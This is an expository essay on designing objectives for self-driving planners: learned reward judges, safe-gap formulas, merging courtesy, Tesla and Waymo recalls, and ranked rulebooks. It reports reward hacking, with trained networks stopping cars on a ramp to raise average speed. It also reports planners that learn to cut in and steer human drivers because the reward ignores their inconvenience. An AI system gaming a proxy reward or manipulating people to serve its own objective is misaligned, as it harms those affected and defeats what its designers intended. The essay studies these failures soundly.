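Designers already use vision-language models as rewards for training planners. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a network compares the camera image with a written description of good or bad driving and turns the similarity into a reward. *DriveCritic* and *DriveJudge* both suggest using their judges in training, but neither tries it.

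*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why a judge that agrees with people on existing data may fail in this role. The judge learns from one range of examples, but a system trained to score well with it produces different ones, which may have been rare or absent in that data. DriveCritic learned from human trajectories and a fixed list of alternatives, and DriveJudge's clips all show human driving. The zigzag plans that appeared when planners were trained on the PDM score don't resemble the examples in either dataset.

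Bakshi and Bose provide the clearest test of this. Their simulated robots did much worse after intensive search, even though the learned reward still agreed with most human judgements. DriveCritic and DriveJudge also agree with most of their labels, so their accuracy is no reason to expect better results from them under intensive search. The nearest evidence for cars is the search with TOAD, in which two learned scorers made a good planner much worse. But those scorers had learned to predict a rule-based score, and no one seems to have run the same test on a driving judge trained on human preferences.

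One remedy is to limit the search. Bakshi and Bose's planner tries many variations of a plan and averages them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. A setting called the temperature determines how much more weight they get. Bakshi and Bose derived a limit on this setting that the planner can check as it runs, and a threshold for when it is better not to search at all.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes collecting human feedback after the optimisation. A designer writes a reward function and trains a system on it, and people then compare the system's behaviour with that of a trusted reference system. The method corrects the reward function only where it gave high scores to behaviour that people disliked, and the cycle repeats. For a car, people would judge the odd driving that the optimisation had just produced, which ratings collected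 in advance are unlikely to cover.

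## Merging into traffic: average speed, safe gaps and courtesy

Someone joining a busy motorway often needs another driver to slow down slightly. Most of the objectives described so far treat other road users as moving obstacles, which works badly on a slip road because the size of the gap depends on how other drivers react to the merging car. Researchers have tried average speed, a formal safe distance and a penalty for inconveniencing others as objectives for merging, and each goes wrong in a different way.

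### Average speed and the car that stays on the ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained a neural network to control automated cars in a simulated motorway merge. The network sets each car's acceleration based on the position and speed of that car and of the vehicles directly in front and behind. The rest of the traffic consists of simulated human drivers, who go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car ahead.

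The true objective was to keep commutes short and acceleration low. The training reward replaced commute time with the seemingly equivalent measure of average vehicle speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed traffic on the main road. Larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the main road no longer had to slow down, but the average commute got longer because the people on the ramp never reached their destinations.

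A made-up example shows how both averages can rise. Suppose 19 cars are driving along a 1.5 km stretch at 25 m/s and one car is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 drive at 23 m/s. If it keeps waiting, the average speed is 19 × 25 / 20, or 23.75 m/s. Stopping scores better here whenever merging would slow the traffic by more than 5 per cent. However long the stationary car waits, it can lower the average speed by only a twentieth, while its commute takes longer and longer.

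Average commute time is a better measure, but it can also favour holding the car back. If the car merges, everyone takes about 65 seconds. If it waits, the other 19 take 60 seconds each, and the average is lower as long as the waiting car's whole trip takes less than 164 seconds. Some people would consider it efficient for one driver to lose up to 99 seconds so that 19 others could each save five, but the driver on the ramp would probably disagree.

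Pan and colleagues plotted both rewards against the size of the network, without listing the values. As the networks grew, the proxy reward rose and the true reward fell, abruptly at the point where the cars began to stop. One of the researchers then labelled trained networks as acceptable or problematic according to their true reward. Excluding ambiguous cases, 7 of the 23 networks trained on average speed were problematic, as were 9 of the 16 trained with a reward that measured speed only near the merge.

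A designer could have noticed this flaw early, because average speed and the true reward were negatively correlated over 30 simulated runs. But in most of the other tasks that Pan and colleagues studied, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, and stronger optimisation still sometimes lowered the true reward.

They also tried to detect problematic networks without using the true reward, by comparing each network's accelerations with those of a small, trusted network. For the average-speed task, three versions of this detector ranked a problematic network as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53, 55 and 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

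### A formula for the safe gap

A planner can instead optimize for its own passenger and treat safety as a hard constraint. The best-known proposal of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye presented in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). No car can guarantee that it will never be hit, so RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes a crash.

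Its central rule is to keep enough distance to stop even if the car in front brakes hard. The smallest safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- d is the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
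- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the braking that the rear car will at least apply afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

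Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The four terms are 10, 0.4, 57.8 and −25 m, so the safe distance is 43 m. At that speed a car covers 43 m in 2.2 seconds.

This rule forbids tiny gaps that a time-to-collision test can accept. *Vision Zero* (2019), which applies RSS to automatic braking for human drivers, describes a car doing 10 m/s just 3 cm behind one doing 9.99 m/s. The cars would take three seconds to touch, so an emergency braking system based on time-to-collision treats the situation as safe. With the values above, the minimum gap under RSS is about 16 m.

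The distance depends heavily on the assumptions, as changing one value at a time shows:

| Assumption | Safe distance at 20 m/s | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| Values above | 43 m | 2.2 s |
| Own braking at least 6 m/s² | 24 m | 1.2 s |
| Own braking at least 8 m/s² | 14 m | 0.7 s |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 35 m | 1.7 s |
| Front car could stop instantly | 68 m | 3.4 s |
| Response time of 1 s | 63 m | 3.1 s |

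The mathematics guarantees that the car won't hit the one in front as long as the front car brakes no harder than B and the other assumptions hold. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a very high B would make normal traffic impossible, and they want regulators to set the values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the choice as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness" and warns that overly cautious values would worsen traffic flow and probably annoy other drivers.

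The values also have to change with road conditions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) compares an icy hill with flat, dry pavement and concludes that people are unlikely to want a car that keeps the same worst-case distance everywhere. It proposes dividing driving conditions into narrow ranges and proving safety separately for each.

### The gaps people keep

A gap of 2.2 seconds is close to what driving instructors teach. According to *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019), several US driver training programmes consider it hard to drive safely with a gap of less than 2 seconds. Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers who leave less than 0.9 seconds, and the Swedish police fine drivers who leave less than 1 second.

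Most people drive closer than the formula allows. The same paper reports gaps from 1,341 stretches of car-following in NGSIM, a public collection of vehicle movements filmed on US highways. The curve fitted to these gaps has a median of about 1.5 seconds and puts nearly four-fifths of gaps below 2.2 seconds. In *Single-vehicle data of highway traffic*, almost one driver in four kept a gap of less than a second, and such gaps were more common in free-flowing traffic than in congestion. The shortest gaps in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) were 0.44 seconds on highways and 0.80 seconds on local roads.

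A car that joins between two others needs a safe distance in front and has to leave one behind. With both at 43 m and a car 4.5 m long, the space between the two other cars has to be 91 m, or 4.5 seconds at 20 m/s. On the fitted curve, fewer than one gap in a hundred is that long. If all cars can count on braking at 6 m/s², about 11 per cent of the gaps are long enough, and at 8 m/s² the share is 43 per cent. Whether the car can merge at all may therefore depend on a braking assumption. (These shares are rough. The curve covers only cars that are following one another, so it leaves out the longer openings between groups of cars, and a human driver behind would need more than half a second to respond.)

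Under RSS, a car can indicate and wait for someone to make room if there is no gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule that would allow lane changes only if everyone else could carry on undisturbed, because a car following it would block traffic. But one of their five basic rules is that right of way "is given, not taken", so in dense traffic the car depends on other drivers' goodwill.

Once the car is on the motorway, a 43 m gap ahead of it attracts drivers who want to change lanes. If another car of the same length and speed moves into the middle of the gap, about 19 m remain, and RSS requires the following car to brake at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again. This takes about a second and slows it from 72 to 57 km/h. The driver behind it has to slow down too, and the gap that opens up in front leaves room for yet another car to move in.

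### Planning around the other driver's reaction

A human driver who wants to merge often edges towards the lane and expects the car behind to slow down. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that can do the same. It chooses the plan

u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

where x is the current state of the road, u_R is the automated car's plan, R_R is its reward and u_H* is the human driver's predicted response to that plan. "Argmax" means the plan with the highest reward. To predict the response, the planner assumes that the driver is also maximising a reward, such as avoiding a collision and staying in lane. The researchers learned the weights of that reward from people in a driving simulator, using inverse reinforcement learning.

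If the planner predicts that the other driver will hold a steady speed whatever happens, it forecasts a collision from merging in front, so the car merges behind. If it predicts that the driver will brake, it forecasts no collision, and merging in front scores best. The reward has no penalty for inconveniencing the driver, so making them brake doesn't lower the automated car's score.

Nobody programmed the planner to cut in. It also found that blocking two lanes would make a driver move into a third, and that backing up slightly at a junction would get the other driver to go first. In a user study, these actions tended to have the planned effect on real drivers. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), a later paper co-written by Sadigh, notes that a car optimising its own reward can implicitly "manipulate" the human driver.

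The plan is safe only if the other driver brakes, and a driver looking at a phone may not. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020), the car calls off the merge when it senses that the driver is distracted.

A later version of the planner can test a driver to find out more about them. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) reward the car for reducing its uncertainty about a driver's style or attention, as well as for making progress. The car may inch forward at a junction to see whether it can go through. In their experiments, testing drivers this way gave much better estimates than passive observation. But the driver being tested may just see a car starting to pull out, and the reward doesn't count how unpleasant that is.

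People edge into traffic too, and a car that never did so might wait a long time. But better forecasts of human reactions make this planner's driving pushier, even though the reward has not changed. Leaving other people's inconvenience out of the reward mattered less in older planners because they kept out of everyone's way.

### A price for inconvenience

Anca Dragan, who helped design that planner, was also one of the researchers who proposed a remedy. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add a courtesy term to the cost function:

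C = C_self + λ × max(0, C_H − C_alt)

C_self is the car's ordinary cost for safety, speed, comfort and reaching its goal. C_H is the other driver's cost given the car's plan, and C_alt is what that cost would have been in some alternative situation. The weight λ sets how much the difference between C_H and C_alt matters.

Suppose merging in front costs the car 2 and merging behind costs it 5. Merging in front also forces the other driver to brake, which raises that driver's cost from 1 to 5. The car merges in front if its objective has no courtesy term. The courtesy term adds λ times the other driver's extra cost, so merging in front costs 2 + 4λ and the car merges behind if λ is above 0.75.

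The simplest way to include the other driver would be to add C_H itself to the car's objective. Sun and colleagues decided against this because the car would then be penalized for every inconvenience to the driver, including those the car did not cause, and might become too cautious. The car also gets no bonus for making the driver better off than in the alternative, because people tend to mind losses more than they value equal gains.

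The researchers tested this in a one-tenth-scale simulation. When both cars started at 0.85 m/s (about 31 km/h at full size), the automated car without the courtesy term cut in closely and made the human driver brake. As λ increased, the car left a larger gap, until the driver could keep a steady speed. At a starting speed of 0.9 m/s, the car with the courtesy term slowed down and merged behind the driver. In another simulation, the car with this term waited in the middle of a junction for an oncoming driver to pass instead of turning left in front of them.

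Sun and colleagues tested whether people drive this way, using 153 lane changes from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80 in California. They learned the weights from 100 of these, once with the courtesy term and once without, and planned the other 53 with each set. With the courtesy term, the planned paths were closer to the human drivers' paths and left more room for the driver behind. Since the program had not learned from these 53 lane changes, the result is reasonable evidence that something like courtesy affects how people merge.

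The learned weights are less informative. Adding the courtesy term reduced the weight on keeping to the desired speed from 20,800 to 196 and raised the weight on jerk from 580 to 67,000. Since one extra term changed both weights more than a hundredfold, a designer should not treat any learned weight, including λ, as a measure of how much people care about what it weights.

The car counts as courteous because it reduces another driver's estimated cost. Nobody asked the drivers in the recordings whether they felt inconvenienced, and nobody rode in the car or drove alongside it.

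### Compared with what?

The courtesy term depends on which alternative the designer chooses. Sun and colleagues considered three: the automated car is not on the road, it does everything it can to help the other driver, or it carries on as before.

In a simple lane change, all three give the same result, because the driver in the other lane would have continued undisturbed. They differ when a human driver wants to turn right onto a road and the automated car is approaching on that road from the left. If the car were absent or entirely helpful, the driver could turn at once. If the car carried on as it was, the driver would have to slow down anyway.

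In the earlier example, the car's cost is 2 if it keeps its speed and 5 if it brakes, while the driver's cost is 1 for turning at once and 5 for waiting. If inconvenience is measured against an absent or helpful car, going first inconveniences the driver by 4, and with λ = 1 the car gives way. If it is measured against a car that carries on, going first adds no inconvenience, so the car goes first however large λ is. The simulations showed the same pattern.

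Carrying on is closest to ordinary priority here, since drivers on the main road don't usually stop for everyone who wants to join. But when the automated car is the one joining, this alternative entitles the driver in the lane to an undisturbed trip, so a car with a large λ may wait indefinitely, even though many drivers would happily let one car in. None of the three alternatives includes the expectation that people will take turns.

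In another simulation, the automated car blocked a driver whom the courtesy term left out. The car had to pass an obstacle by using the oncoming lane, while another car waited behind it. With a large λ that applied only to the oncoming driver, the automated car backed up to block the car behind until the oncoming driver had passed. Sun and colleagues admit that this may not be practical on a real road. They also say that choosing λ and being courteous to many people at once remain open problems. They suggest that designers might make cars more courteous than people are, especially when nobody is on board.

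### Selfish, prosocial and competitive drivers

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, describe how much a driver gives way with a concept from psychology called social value orientation. They express it as an angle φ, which determines how a driver weighs their own reward against someone else's:

g = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

| Type of driver | Angle | Weight on own reward | Weight on other's reward |
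|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Egoistic | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 |

If a driver loses 2 points by letting someone in and the other person gains 3, the driver gives way when 3 sin(φ) is greater than 2 cos(φ), which is true for angles above about 34° in this range. A prosocial driver lets the car in, an egoistic driver doesn't, and a competitive driver would give up some points to keep it out.

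The automated car estimates the angle by predicting how the driver would move at each possible value and comparing those predictions with what the driver does. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges in NGSIM recordings from US Highway 101. As a baseline, they predicted each driver's path assuming that everyone else would stay in lane. Modelling the drivers as egoists who respond to each other reduced the squared position error by 5 per cent. Using the best fixed angle for each merge reduced it by 18 per cent, and updating the angle continuously reduced it by 25 per cent.

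The angle changed a lot during a merge. In one example, the driver in the lane looked egoistic at 2 seconds and did not let the other car in. By 5 seconds the driver had dropped back and looked prosocial, and after the merge the estimate returned to egoistic. The driver's character probably didn't change twice in a few seconds. Someone who brakes because a car is forcing its way in moves much like someone who brakes out of kindness, so the angle is more useful as a short-term prediction than as a measure of goodwill.

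In the recordings, people also seemed to drive more competitively when they were the ones merging (p < 0.002). Schwarting and colleagues therefore suggest that an automated car could become more competitive during a merge, because other drivers would find that predictable. *RACE-SM* (2024), a system that learns to join from a slip road, rules out competitive driving by using only angles from 0° to 90° in its reward function. Copying people and treating them well are different aims, and the formula doesn't determine which one the designer should choose.

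Schwarting and colleagues tested the automated car's own driving only in simulation. In one test, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic. It let two egoistic drivers pass, then turned when a third, altruistic driver slowed down. Waiting for the altruistic driver is efficient and probably what most people would do. But if automated cars become good at recognising considerate drivers, those drivers will have to give way more often than the rest.

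*Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) takes the opposite approach. It relies on the automated cars to behave altruistically and steer the traffic towards a result that is good for everyone. It does not assume that people will make room, because their willingness to do so varies so much.

### Whether people take advantage of a polite car

Drivers have little reason to wait for a car they know will give way. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a game-theoretic analysis by Millard-Ball, which predicts that people will routinely take the gap in front of a car that always yields, and a field experiment by Soni and colleagues, in which participants accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when the other car was automated.

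Alhuraish and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary traffic. From 25,906 short recordings made by Waymo cars, they extracted 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in which a human driver cut in front of another human driver.

| Measure | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
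| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

When the researchers compared only cases with similar speeds, the gaps differed by a similar amount (7.51 m and 9.25 m). At the median speeds in the table, the RSS formula with the earlier values gives a minimum gap of about 18 m in front of the Waymo car and 13 m in front of a human driver. Both groups cut in much closer than that.

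This doesn't establish that people were exploiting the Waymo cars. Alhuraish and colleagues also suggest that drivers trust these cars to brake smoothly, and are right to judge a smaller gap safe. The researchers see the larger speed difference as a sign of exploitation, but a driver who is pulling away from the car behind needs less room, and in 91 per cent of the cases involving a Waymo car the gap was not closing. The lower share of gaps under 5 m also fits poorly with the idea that drivers were reckless.

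The measurements also seem inconsistent. In front of the Waymo cars, the median for the smallest distance during the whole lane change is 12.1 m, but the median at the moment of entry is only 7.58 m. If both are distances between bumpers, as the paper defines them, and the lane change includes that moment, the smallest distance cannot have the larger median. The direction of the difference between Waymo cars and human drivers may still be right, since the smallest distance was also shorter for the Waymo cars (12.1 m, compared with 13.2 m for human drivers), but the exact size is doubtful.

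The researchers recommend that planners add at least 2 m to their safety buffer. The larger buffer would protect the car against close cut-ins, but if it led the car to keep a longer gap, other drivers could also cut in more easily.

The courtesy term has a similar weakness. In the earlier example with λ = 0.5, the car merges in front at a total cost of 4. If the planner estimates that another driver minds braking twice as much, with a cost of 9 above the undisturbed level instead of 4, the total rises to 6.5 and the car merges behind. An impatient driver therefore gets more room than a patient one, and people could learn to look impatient.

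Making the car more assertive would reduce this problem, but designers first have to judge how cautious it already is, and their answer will depend on the measure they use. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 108 test runs in which another vehicle cut in front of an automated one. On one measure, 98 of the runs counted as "ultra-conservative". On another, based on the smallest gap, only 20 were ultra-conservative, while 36 were normal and 18 were assertive or aggressive. GT Sophy's designers could at least ask stewards and test drivers whether the car was too timid or too aggressive.

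Automation may also change how people treat one another. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado et al., 2023) reports experiments in which participants had to coordinate with each other while driving. Automatic steering assistance made them less likely to return a favour, even after the researchers switched it off. Giving them a way to communicate did not help, because they rarely used it when the assistance was on. Shirado et al. did not find the same problem with automatic braking. They think this may be because automatic braking supports people's decisions about when to give way, whereas automatic steering replaces them. Drivers make room for a merging car partly out of a habit of returning favours, so an automated car could weaken the habit it relies on even if it always merges safely.

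## Traffic rules: rolling stops, exceptions and ranked rules

Traffic law is harder to put into an objective than it looks, even though legislators have already written it down. Drivers routinely break some of the rules, and in some situations a driver who follows the posted rule does the wrong thing.

### Tesla's rolling stops

At an all-way stop, a common kind of junction in the United States, every approach has a stop sign, and drivers have to halt before taking turns to cross. Many slow to walking pace and roll through if nobody else is there. In October 2020, Tesla released a test version of its Full Self-Driving software that let cars do the same. Tesla later described the feature to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car rolled through only under these conditions:

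- The feature was switched on in the car's settings.
- The junction was an all-way stop.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
- Visibility on the approach was good enough.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then recalled all 53,822 cars with the software. Starting in early February, it disabled the feature with an over-the-air update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. Its *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* tells owners that the company acted "proactively" and does not mention the two meetings.

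This behaviour was deliberate, unlike the loopholes that GT Sophy found in its collision penalties. Tesla's engineers had decided when a car could break the rule, and their conditions were probably stricter than the ones many drivers apply.

The case involves three separate standards: what drivers do, what passengers accept and what the law allows. Many drivers roll through empty junctions, so a planner trained to imitate them would learn to do the same. The people in these cars apparently accepted it, since the feature had to be switched on and Tesla had received no field reports about it in 15 months. However, they had volunteered to try unfinished software, so they were not typical passengers. Rolling stops are illegal in most states, as Motor Authority pointed out when the recall became public.

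The law has a reason to be stricter than common practice. A full stop gives a driver or a computer more time to notice someone it has missed, and two of Tesla's conditions depended on the software detecting whoever was near the junction. A full stop also reassures a pedestrian at the kerb, who cannot tell whether an approaching car has detected them.

A year after that recall, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same system. Fortune (2023) reports that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour again included failing to stop completely.

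### When the posted rule gives way

A police officer's hand signal overrides a traffic light, and cones override lane markings. In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had trouble with both hand signals and cones.

Waymo's cars began having trouble with cones in spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo's recall of 3,871 vehicles and lists 13 events. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. In the San Francisco area, seven drove between cones into lanes under construction, all on 18 May. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said that his car had sped up to 70 mph in the closed lane and that he and his fiancée had "felt completely helpless".

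Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

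The same month, a Waymo car met a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves slowly across all lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back. Nearly all drivers stay behind it, even without a sign. The Waymo car tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first roadblock confused him too, but he slowed down because an officer swerving with lights flashing clearly did not want to be passed. He concludes that driving is social behaviour as well as rule-following.

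California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, and said the ban would last until Waymo showed that it had corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the department's spokesperson dated the latest entries to 5 November, but the recall filing gives 9 November for what seem to be the same events.

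On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of no related collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy. The other concerns junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions until its view of the officer was temporarily blocked. Waymo had completed the update for this problem on 6 November.

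California has also tried to make some exceptions easier for software to follow. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new rules that let emergency officials declare an area off limits to automated vehicles, and any already inside must leave. A car that receives such an order doesn't have to interpret an officer's gestures. But someone has to issue the order first, so it is of little use when an officer steps into a junction to direct traffic because the lights have failed.

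### Two sensible rules for a school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then set off again too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's unusually specific explanation.

Waymo's software also has features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, an update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and made the car drive on to clear the way. The rules to wait for school buses and to avoid blocking them are both reasonable, and both were in the software before the update, but they had not conflicted in this way until then.

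Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. In November 2025 it updated all 3,067 vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way. Yet Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after that update. NHTSA is now examining whether the remedy was adequate. Either the new priority did not take effect in every situation or the cars had another fault.

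### What these incidents reveal about the objective

Waymo and Tesla do not publish their cost functions, so outsiders can't check whether a flawed objective caused any of these incidents. A car with a perfect objective can still enter a closed lane if it fails to detect the cones. It can also make mistakes if it mispredicts another driver or meets a situation its designers never considered.

According to the filings, the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closures, which suggests a problem with perception or with the information they had about roadworks. Waymo attributed the May incidents near San Francisco to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Misplaced priority is a fault in how the planner weighed its options, whereas failing to recognise the zone means it lacked the right information. It is unclear from the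 filing how much each contributed.

A recall over flooded roads seems closer to a planning fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected water they might not be able to drive through, then slowed down but didn't stop. The cause could still have been a weight in a cost function, a missing hand-written rule or a network trained on too few floods.

A company could test these explanations by replaying an incident in simulation and giving the planner the correct position of every cone and the true movements of every vehicle. If the car still drove into the closed lane, the fault would be in the planner or its objective. None of these filings reports such a test.

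### A double-parked van and a fine

Even with perfect perception, a designer would have to decide when the car may break a rule. Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane on a two-way street with a solid centre line, and the planner expects it to stay for 60 seconds. The oncoming lane is empty. The car has three options:

- It can wait behind the van.
- It can squeeze past inside its lane, which leaves a gap of 0.3 m.
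- It can cross the line by 0.7 m, which leaves a gap of 1 m.

The simplest way to include the law is to add a penalty for each violation. Suppose the cost function adds 1 for every second of delay, 50 for every metre by which the gap falls short of 1 m, and 30 for crossing the line. If the totals are 60 for waiting, 35 for squeezing past and 30 for crossing the line, the car crosses, as most drivers would.

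As with the cyclist on the narrow road, though, the car will break any rule if doing so saves enough time. If it is stuck behind a learner driver who will delay it by 45 seconds, the penalty for crossing the line to overtake is still 30, so the car overtakes illegally.

Raising the centre-line penalty to 50 keeps the car behind the learner, as the designer wanted, but it also changes what the car does at the van. Waiting still has a penalty of 60 and squeezing past still has a penalty of 35. Squeezing past is now the option with the lowest penalty, so the car passes the van with a gap of only 0.3 m.

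The right fine also differs greatly between rules. Braking from 5.6 mph to a halt and pulling away again, both at 2 m/s², takes only about 1.25 seconds longer than rolling through. A fine of 2 would therefore make the car stop at every empty junction but do almost nothing to keep it on its side of the road. Real legal penalties offer little guidance because fines and prison time are hard to convert into one unit.

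### The van and a hard constraint

The designer could instead forbid the car from crossing the line or passing within 1 m of an obstacle. The car then won't overtake the learner driver illegally, but it also can't get past the stopped van. If the van's driver takes half an hour to make a delivery, the car will wait that long with a queue behind it.

If the designer also forbids standing in a traffic lane for more than a minute, every trajectory is illegal once the minute is up. The planner then discards them all and needs an emergency procedure to decide what to do.

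Lawmakers deal with this by writing exceptions. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if they need to and the road is clear. A designer can copy the exception into the constraint, and the car will then pass the van properly.

However, the cars in a queue at a red light are also stationary. A person knows that the exception is meant for the van and not the queue, but the designer has to define the difference for a program. The van's hazard lights or empty driver's seat might help. Each test will fail in some scenes, so the designer has to add more exceptions.

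### The van and a rulebook

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed ranking the rules instead. They used the method at nuTonomy, the self-driving car company where they worked.

In a rulebook, each rule is a function that measures how badly a drive violates it, with a value of 0 if the drive obeys the rule. Censi and colleagues advise against rules that record only whether a violation happened. For a speed limit, they suggest measuring the time spent above it, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed. For a collision with a person, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the body. A planner that cannot avoid a violation can then still choose a smaller one.

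The rulebook also says which rules rank above which. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

The preferred drive may be worse on one rule only if it is better on a more important one. When all the rules form a single ranking, this works like alphabetical order. The planner compares two drives on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

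The van example needs three rules, each with a violation score for each option:

| Rule | Wait | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't stay blocked (1 if blocked) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave a gap of 1 m (metres short) | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Keep to the lane (metres over the line) | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Suppose the rules rank in the order of the table. Waiting is ruled out because it does worst on the first rule, not staying blocked. The other two options tie on that rule, but squeezing past does worse on the second, leaving a gap, so the car crosses the line. If keeping to the lane ranks above leaving a gap, the car squeezes past instead. If both rank above not staying blocked, the car waits, as it did with hard constraints.

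Censi and colleagues compared the first two rankings in planning tests for a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when the gap was ranked higher. When the lane was ranked higher, the path stayed inside it and passed close to the vehicle.

A rule about saving time can go at the bottom of the ranking. Saving time then can't justify breaking any rule above it, so the car won't overtake the learner illegally or roll through a stop sign at three in the morning. The planner can also always choose an option, because the ranking forbids none outright. If every option is bad, the planner picks the one that breaks the most important rule least.

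A rulebook doesn't have to rank every rule against every other. If it leaves the lane and the gap unranked, both ways of passing still rank above waiting, and the manufacturer can choose between them. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a government could rank the most important rules, a region could add its own, and a company could settle the rest. They prove that adding a ranking between two unranked rules, or adding a new rule below all the others, never reverses a preference the rulebook already contained.

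Waymo's school-bus remedy resembles a ranking in a rulebook, because it put staying stopped above getting out of the bus's way. But the filing does not indicate that Waymo's planner uses rulebooks, and Waymo could have achieved the same effect with weights.

### Comparing a ranking with people's choices

*The Reasonable Crowd*, a 2021 study by Helou and colleagues at nuTonomy's successor Motional, tested a rulebook against human judgement. The researchers produced several ways of driving through each of 92 traffic scenes. Annotators compared these drives in pairs and chose the better one. Software scored every drive on 14 rules that experts had written.

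The researchers ranked the rules without using the annotators' answers. They then compared the rulebook's choices with those of several statistical models trained on those answers. One, logistic regression, combines the 14 scores in a weighted sum and converts the sum into a probability, much like the preference models described earlier.

The trained models predicted people's choices well from the 14 scores alone, so experts can write down much of what people look for, at least in these scenes. The rulebook did only somewhat worse, even though, unlike the trained models, it had not been fitted to the answers. The researchers used its mistakes to help identify rules that needed changing and possible new rules.

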